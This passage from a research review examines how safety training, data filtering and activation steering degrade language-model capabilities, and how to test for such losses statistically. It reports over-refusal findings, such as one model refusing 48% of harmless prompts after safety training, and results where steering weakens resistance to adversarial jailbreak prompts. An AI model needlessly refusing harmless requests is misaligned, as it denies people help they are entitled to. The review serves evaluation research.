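Xie and colleagues tested the conjecture about familiar text. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and answers in each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. If a rewrite ran too long or contained comments about the task, they kept the original. They used DirectRefusal and two datasets with more reasoning, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning score is the average of GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro. The safety score is the average share of safe replies on three tests.

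| Training data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Rewriting therefore recovered about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning score for DirectRefusal, a fifth for STAR-1 and somewhat over half for R1-ACT, but at least 9 points of loss remained in every case. On the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the loss from 21 points to 8, but the share of safe replies to jailbreak prompts also fell, from 92% to 82%.

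Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the training text and the model's own style causes the damage. But rewriting the text also replaces one fixed sentence with varied and presumably longer reasoning, so their results fit the other explanation too. STAR-1, whose examples already contained careful reasoning, did the least damage in its original form and gained the least from rewriting.

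One result from Xie and colleagues contradicts the idea that the trade-off between safety and reasoning is unavoidable. They repeated the DirectRefusal training with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that keeps the frozen weights in a compressed format. Training on rewritten examples made the model far safer, with a safety score of 98.7%, and its reasoning score of 59.2% was slightly higher than before safety training. QLoRA training on the original examples isn't a useful comparison because it left all three safety scores unchanged, as if the training had hardly taken hold. The result comes from one training run on one model, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often this version refuses harmless questions.

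They also found that just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score from 38% to 89%. Most of the 1,000 examples may therefore harm reasoning while adding little safety, but the table for the ten-example models has no reasoning scores. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further than rewriting by having the model generate its own safety examples, and it also achieves a favourable balance of safety and reasoning.

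*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training favours those that earn a high reward. For mathematics and programming, the rewards are "verifiable" in the usual sense: they come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a key or running code. For safety, GPT-4o grades the replies against written guidelines, scoring whether the reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the reply is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful.

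The method also tries to prevent safety updates from undoing reasoning. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase a training loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the software replaces g_s with

g̃ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

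Suppose a model had only two weights, with safety gradient g_s = (3, −2) and reasoning gradient g_r = (0, 1). The safety update would raise the second weight, while the reasoning update would lower it. The corrected safety gradient is (3, 0), which does not change the second weight. This correction protects reasoning only approximately, for small steps, and only on the kinds of problems in the training data.

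| Model size | Safety average | General average | Largest drop on one general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0% → 82.7% | 45.9% → 47.4% | 2.0 points (MATH-500) |
| 7 billion | 44.0% → 92.8% | 65.5% → 64.8% | 6.0 points (LiveCodeBench, programming) |
| 14 billion | 65.8% → 94.3% | 73.3% → 73.8% | 3.1 points (MMLU) |

The general averages barely changed. The 6-point drop amounts to ten programming problems out of 166, which could easily be chance, but a 3-point drop on MMLU would be well outside chance if the researchers used the full test. The safety training also included mathematics, programming and general questions, which may have offset some damage. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left these out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

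SAVeR² training had a larger side effect that the general tests don't measure, which is that the model refused many more harmless prompts. Averaged over three tests of needless refusal, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless prompts, and the trained model refused 48%. Adding harmless but alarming prompts to the training lowered this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. The safety and general scores in the table above match those of the version that refuses 48%. The method therefore largely avoids a loss of reasoning, but the claim that it removes the safety tax holds only if needless refusals aren't counted.

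### Which tests moved?

MMLU can miss most of the damage from safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained two ordinary chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then by DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length or format. AdvGLUE contains language questions altered to mislead models.

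| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies (StrongREJECT) | 56.6% → 99.9% | 44.8% → 95.5% |
| MMLU | 71.1% → 69.0% | 73.5% → 72.1% |
| IFEval | 67.3% → 43.3% | 64.3% → 51.9% |
| AdvGLUE | 46.3% → 34.5% | 77.6% → 66.9% |

Llama lost 2 points on MMLU and 24 on IFEval. The MMLU scores are all multiples of 1/1,400, so they probably come from 1,400 questions. With 10% of answers flipping, the smallest loss that a paired comparison of that size could reliably detect is about 2.4 points. A researcher who ran only MMLU could therefore have reported no significant change in a model that had lost more than a third of its instruction-following score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to stop training when MMLU has fallen by 2–5%. Llama's loss would barely have triggered that rule, and Qwen's might not have.

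Sun, Zhang and colleagues reduced the IFEval loss with a method that removes the part of each safety update that overlaps with gradients from a small set of general examples. Llama's loss shrank from 24 points to 10, and Qwen's almost disappeared, though Qwen then lost 3 points on MMLU instead of 1. Their headline figure, the average percentage change on ten tests, is less informative. For Llama, the method raises it from 19.7% to 33.0%, but SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accounts for more than the whole increase. Llama originally scored only 1.9% on SimpleQA, so a few more right answers per hundred make a very large percentage change. It scored 0.3% after ordinary safety training and 3.3% with the method.

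Difficulty alone doesn't explain which tests are sensitive to safety training. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the original DirectRefusal examples, its score fell 54 points on GSM8K, the easiest of their four tests, and only 14 on GPQA, from 39.9% to 25.8%. But GPQA questions have four options, so the smaller drop still erased nearly all of the model's margin over guessing. On MATH500, where guessing hardly helps, its score fell from 81% to 10%.

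After training on R1-ACT, the same model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would earn about 10%. Lost knowledge alone would not lower the score below that, so the model must often have refused, reached the output limit or given an answer that the software couldn't read. Log-likelihood scoring would not have detected this failure.

*SAVeR²* shows that MMLU scores can also fall more than mathematics scores. Alpha-Align, a rival method, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 16.6 points on MMLU but only 3.2 on MATH-500, where the model had started at 94%, near the ceiling. A judge model appears to have assessed written answers to MMLU in that study. Together, these results suggest that a test is more likely to reveal damage from safety training if the model has to write its answer, whatever the subject.

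None of these recent studies reports HellaSwag or CommonsenseQA results. The main evidence that this kind of training lowers HellaSwag scores still comes from InstructGPT, which is based on GPT-3. There seems to be no such evidence for CommonsenseQA.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training, hoping that the model loses only the dangerous ability, but this material can rarely be separated cleanly from useful material. *DETER* (2026) points out that stricter filtering removes more of the documents that teach wanted skills. However, O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology documents out of pretraining and found no loss of unrelated abilities in their models on tests that included MMLU.

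Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger case. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the model's hacking ability to security material in two later stages of training. It removed that material from both stages and kept general programming tasks. On an internal test of writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

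Moonshot would need to give both versions the same general tests to show that the loss was narrow. The general results Maier describes compare the released model, K3.1 Pro, with competitors and with its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had much less reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an internal programming test, against 56.0% for K3, but the version that kept the security material might have scored higher still. A side effect seems most likely in programming, since finding a flaw in code and fixing one require much the same knowledge.

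## What would a convincing check include?

MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA test abilities far from the behaviour being changed, so they are poor at detecting damage to closely related abilities, such as a loss of programming skill after a developer removes security data. A convincing check needs tests of both close and distant abilities, and a limit on acceptable loss that the researcher sets before seeing any scores.

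### Damage that general tests miss

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity, the extent to which steering changes only what it is meant to change. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, which capability controls usually test. Control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity covers that related behaviour under changed conditions, such as prompts written to get round the model's safety training.

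They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives the results for the simplest of their five methods, which adds a vector equal to the difference between mean activations. The examples used to compute the vector included proper refusals of harmful requests, to help preserve those refusals.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to adversarial prompts |
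|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General ability and ordinary refusals mostly held up, but safety under adversarial prompts fell by 15 to 28 points. All five methods, including one designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests, lowered it on all four models. A researcher who ran only MMLU and a standard safety test could have approved most of these vectors. Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial prompts make the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one, and that the vector makes the model more likely to answer anything that looks harmless.

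(The general results for Gemma carry little weight. Its MMLU score was close to guessing, and it scored 0% on grade-school mathematics with and without steering, mainly because it ignored the required answer format.)

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for side effects. They steered three models towards targets such as less bias, fewer hallucinations or more harmful answers, and measured the changes on 17 datasets. They summarise the changes outside the steered area by their root mean square, which they call entanglement. Squaring the changes stops a gain from cancelling a loss. For example, if three tests change by 0, +4 and −8 points, the entanglement is 5.2.

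Entanglement for reasoning tests stayed below 2%. It was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement. There it exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Few people would want such a shift as a by-product of better accuracy, even if it isn't necessarily damage. The reasoning scores may have stayed stable partly because Siu and colleagues screened candidate vectors by how much each one changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

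Free-form writing can fail in its own ways. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models summarise conversations, news articles and scientific papers while steering properties such as sentiment and readability. At strengths above about 2, the models first invented facts that suited the steering target, then at higher strengths repeated words associated with it. Steering sentiment produced more inventions than steering readability did, and larger models tolerated stronger steering. A loop detector would find the repetition but not the invented facts, because a summary containing them can still be fluent.

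### Testing whether a loss is small enough

Goyal and Daumé report that Llama 3.1 8B's 7-point loss on MMLU was not significant. With 500 questions, a drop of about 6 points would be significant even in an unpaired comparison of two single scores, so their test may have been stricter, perhaps because it allowed for variation among their three runs. A loss that isn't statistically significant can still be too large to accept.

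A non-inferiority test is more useful. Medical researchers use it to check whether a cheaper or gentler treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. They first set a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept, as Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies within the margin. The starting assumption is an unacceptable loss, rather than no difference as in an ordinary significance test, so a small, noisy study tends to fail because its data can't rule that loss out.

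For a capability control with n paired questions, a flip rate ρ, an observed loss L and a margin M, the intervention passes if

L + 1.645 √(ρ / n) < M

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only losses count against the intervention.

Suppose a researcher sets a margin of 2 points and tests a steered model on 1,000 questions. Steering makes 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, and accuracy falls by 0.5 points. The standard error is √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 point, so the 95% upper bound on the loss is 0.5 + 1.645, or about 2.1 points. The check narrowly fails because this bound exceeds the margin. An ordinary significance test would not detect a significant loss, because 0.5 points is half a standard error.

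The table shows how using more questions would change the results if the observed loss and the flip rate stayed the same. The last two columns give the chance that an intervention passes, depending on its true loss.

| Paired questions | Standard error (points) | Upper bound on the loss (points) | Result | Chance of passing, no true loss | Chance of passing, true loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
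| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Fails | 64% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 1.4 | Passes | 97% | 83% |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.27 | 0.9 | Passes | over 99% | over 99% |

With 1,000 questions, even a harmless intervention fails the check more than a third of the time. A failure therefore means that the check could not rule out a 2-point loss, and is not evidence of harm.

Singh used flip rates from compressed models to calculate how many questions are needed for a model with no true loss to have an 80% chance of passing. For a 2-point margin, this is typically 2,164 questions on MMLU and 695 on HellaSwag, where fewer answers flip. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to 8,656 on MMLU. These counts are right for a one-sided non-inferiority test. However, Singh presents them for an equivalence test, which must also rule out a gain, and they give only about a 60% chance of passing that test.

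Such tests are still rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, about 7% had enough data to show that accuracy had changed by less than 2 points. About 70% could neither show that nor detect a difference.

### Setting the margin

Researchers have to choose the margin by judgment, since no formula gives it. Axelsson suggests asking what smallest difference would make one reject the new treatment, given its other advantages. A vector that prevents serious harm might justify a loss of 3 points, while one that makes replies slightly more polite might not justify a loss of 1. Axelsson also recommends keeping the margin consistent with what the field counts as an improvement. If researchers report a 2-point gain on MMLU as progress, they can't dismiss a 2-point loss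 as negligible.

Researchers must set the margin, the largest loss they will accept, before they see the results, because someone who has already seen a loss of 1.8 points will find 2 points a natural limit. If there are several tests, an intervention should have to pass all of them. This rule needs no correction for multiple testing, because extra tests only make a false pass less likely. But they also make it harder for a harmless intervention to pass. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only about half the time.

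Raj comes closest to a full check of this kind. Raj tried caps of 1, 3 and 5 points on the loss in MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores, applied them to the confidence bound on the loss rather than the observed loss, and retested the chosen strengths on new questions. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept both their behavioural effect and their general scores under the 1-point cap, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point cap and 76.8% under the 5-point cap.

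The low figure at 1 point doesn't show that most of those settings reduce accuracy by more than a point. The final tests had between 1,172 and 1,500 questions each. Even with 1,500 questions and no observed loss, a setting fails a 1-point limit if more than about one answer in 20 flips between right and wrong, so a limit that small requires a larger test.

An intervention can also pass a capability control by mistake if the software never applies the steering vector, because the "steered" model then matches its baseline exactly and passes any margin. Axelsson warns of a similar problem in comparing treatments, where careless delivery makes the two look alike and so favours the new one. A researcher should therefore confirm, in the same run, that the behaviour did change.

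### Which tests to run

Running full multiple-choice test sets is the way to gain precision with the least compute, since letter scoring takes one forward pass per question. Full sets also have enough questions to examine the few subjects most at risk. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions that flipped, which are the only ones that reveal a change. However, they worked with compressed models, and steering may flip different questions.

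Kübler and colleagues also give a reason to run the baseline twice. Small rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together, so an unmodified model can give different answers to the same questions even when it always picks the most probable token. If 6% of answers flip between two baseline runs and 9% flip under steering, the vector did not cause most of the flips. They cite earlier work in which reasoning models' accuracy moved by up to 9 points for such reasons.

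At least one test should make the model write at length on something difficult, because multiple-choice scores can stay level while written answers get worse. The test is suitable if the baseline model passes many questions and fails some. Researchers should decide how the software will extract answers before running the test. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to grade-school mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

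Evaluators should run a repetition detector on several hundred long outputs from ordinary prompts, since answers to exam questions may end before a loop begins. If none of 300 outputs contains a loop, the true rate of looping is probably below about 1%. Someone should also check a sample of the outputs for invented facts, which the detector cannot find.

### Random vectors and plain instructions

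A convincing check would compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors lower the MMLU score as much, the loss comes from pushing the activations that far in any direction. If they don't lower it, something about the chosen direction interferes with general ability. The comparison also tests the safety result, which would mean little if any disturbance of that size produced it. In Raj's study, the steering vectors changed behaviour substantially more than random vectors of equal length did.

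An average over many random vectors can be misleading because each one is about as likely to push a behaviour down as up. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) also examined the spread of the vectors' effects. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the steering vector with 320 random ones. The steering vector shifted the model's preference between answers by 4.2 units. None of the random vectors shifted it as much, but one in 20 shifted it by more than 2.3.

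Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disruption, since a model is far more sensitive in some directions than in others. For a small vector v at strength α, Luo and colleagues use the approximation

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where KL is the divergence on neutral prompts, and the matrix F describes the model's sensitivity in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀFv. They therefore adjusted the strength of every random vector until it disturbed neutral predictions about as much as the real one did.

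Random vectors of the same length as the real one are the natural starting point for explaining a drop in MMLU, because matching them on disruption would remove part of the difference under study. Matching on disruption is fairer when judging whether the safety effect is specific to the real vector. One random vector is too few for either purpose. With 19, the real vector can reach significance at the 5% level only by ranking first out of 20.

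A convincing check must also compare steering with a plain instruction in the prompt, because there is little reason to accept any loss from steering if an instruction achieves the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that instructions had a negligible effect on the quality of summaries but were weaker than steering in small models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of summaries from Llama's 1-billion-parameter model rose from −0.08 to 0.27 with an instruction and to 0.79 with steering at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

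A fair check compares versions of the model whose behaviour has changed by the same amount, including one that combines steering with prompting. In Gemma 12B, moving sentiment by half a unit required a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 when the prompt also requested the change.

### Choosing the strength

Testing a range of strengths shows how much room there is for error in choosing the strength. A vector that lowers accuracy by half a point at α = 1 is a safer choice if it lowers accuracy by 1 point at α = 1.5 than if it lowers it by 20. The range should extend past the intended strength until the model clearly fails, which also shows that the tests can detect damage.

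Researchers must then choose the strength using questions that are not in the final test, since the best of eight noisy results is partly luck. Raj chose the layer on one set of behavioural questions and the strength with the help of 1,500 MMLU questions, then used 1,500 others for the final check. If a setting failed that check, Raj counted it as a failure and did not choose another. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) repeats its selection over five random splits of the questions, which shows whether a conclusion depends on one lucky split.

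Even this separation protects only the abilities that the tests measure. Raj also tested grade-school mathematics and how well the model predicts ordinary text, neither of which had been used to choose the settings. Raj found that settings that passed the three main tests could still worsen performance on these measures. Keeping one or two tests out of the selection entirely is a simple way to look for such losses.

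### Consistency across repeated trials

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of reliability. Suppose a model always answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other ten. After steering, it has a 90% chance of getting each of the 100 right. Its average score stays at 90%, but the share of questions it gets right four times in a row falls from 90% to 66% (0.9⁴).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability in 18 unsteered models. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on every try at every variant in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between sometimes and always succeeding ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. The questions make models look less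 reliable than they are on typical tasks, because each family started from a question that some model had already failed.

None of the studies described here measured whether steering widens this gap. A check could easily do so by sampling four replies to each question in a written test and reporting both the average score and the share of questions with four right answers. Repeated sampling also makes the average more precise. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, because the test would then measure a different model from the one people will use.

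### What a 100-question check can claim

Running every check on every steered version takes too much compute. A sensible first step is to run 500 multiple-choice questions on the baseline and at each of eight strengths, which takes 4,500 forward passes if the software scores answers by letter. Running all of MMLU on just the baseline and the chosen version takes about 28,000 more, compared with 126,000 for the baseline and all eight strengths. The written test needs more compute because four 500-token replies to each of 500 problems make a million tokens per version, so it may have to be skipped for random vectors and rejected strengths.

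A student project may have the resources for only 100 questions. Suppose accuracy falls from 71% to 69%, with six right answers turning wrong and four wrong ones turning right. The upper bound on the loss is then about 7 points. From this, the student could claim that the vector at the strength tested didn't ruin the model's ability to choose answers, but not that general ability was preserved.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) has a useful convention for wording such results. Researchers who work out a bound after seeing the data may say that it rules out an effect of that size, but they should not declare equivalence. If the bound is wider than any margin they could defend, they should call the result inconclusive. A student might write: "On 100 MMLU questions scored by letter at α = 1, accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. This makes a loss of more than about 7 points unlikely. We can't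 rule out smaller losses, and we did not test written answers." Reading 50 long replies would add more to this project than another 50 multiple-choice questions.

### Before deployment

A developer about to release a steered or retrained model needs stronger evidence, since millions of people may use it in ways that the tests don't cover. Yang and colleagues observe that existing steering benchmarks each cover only some of the relevant side effects, so one suite is unlikely to be enough. The developer should test all three kinds of specificity, with adversarial prompts that weren't used to build or tune the intervention, because Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning against known attacks may not protect a model from new ones. The tests should also cover needless refusals, the languages that customers use and the tasks they pay for.

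Releasing the model's answer to each question would let outsiders check the result against a margin they chose themselves. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with such data for the tests the claim relied on.

A developer that updates a model regularly should also keep comparing it with the original. Axelsson describes how each treatment in a series can be nearly as good as the one before, while the last is much worse than the first. If five safety updates each lowered the score by 1 point, each would meet a 2-point margin against the previous version, given large enough tests, but the total drop would be 5 points.
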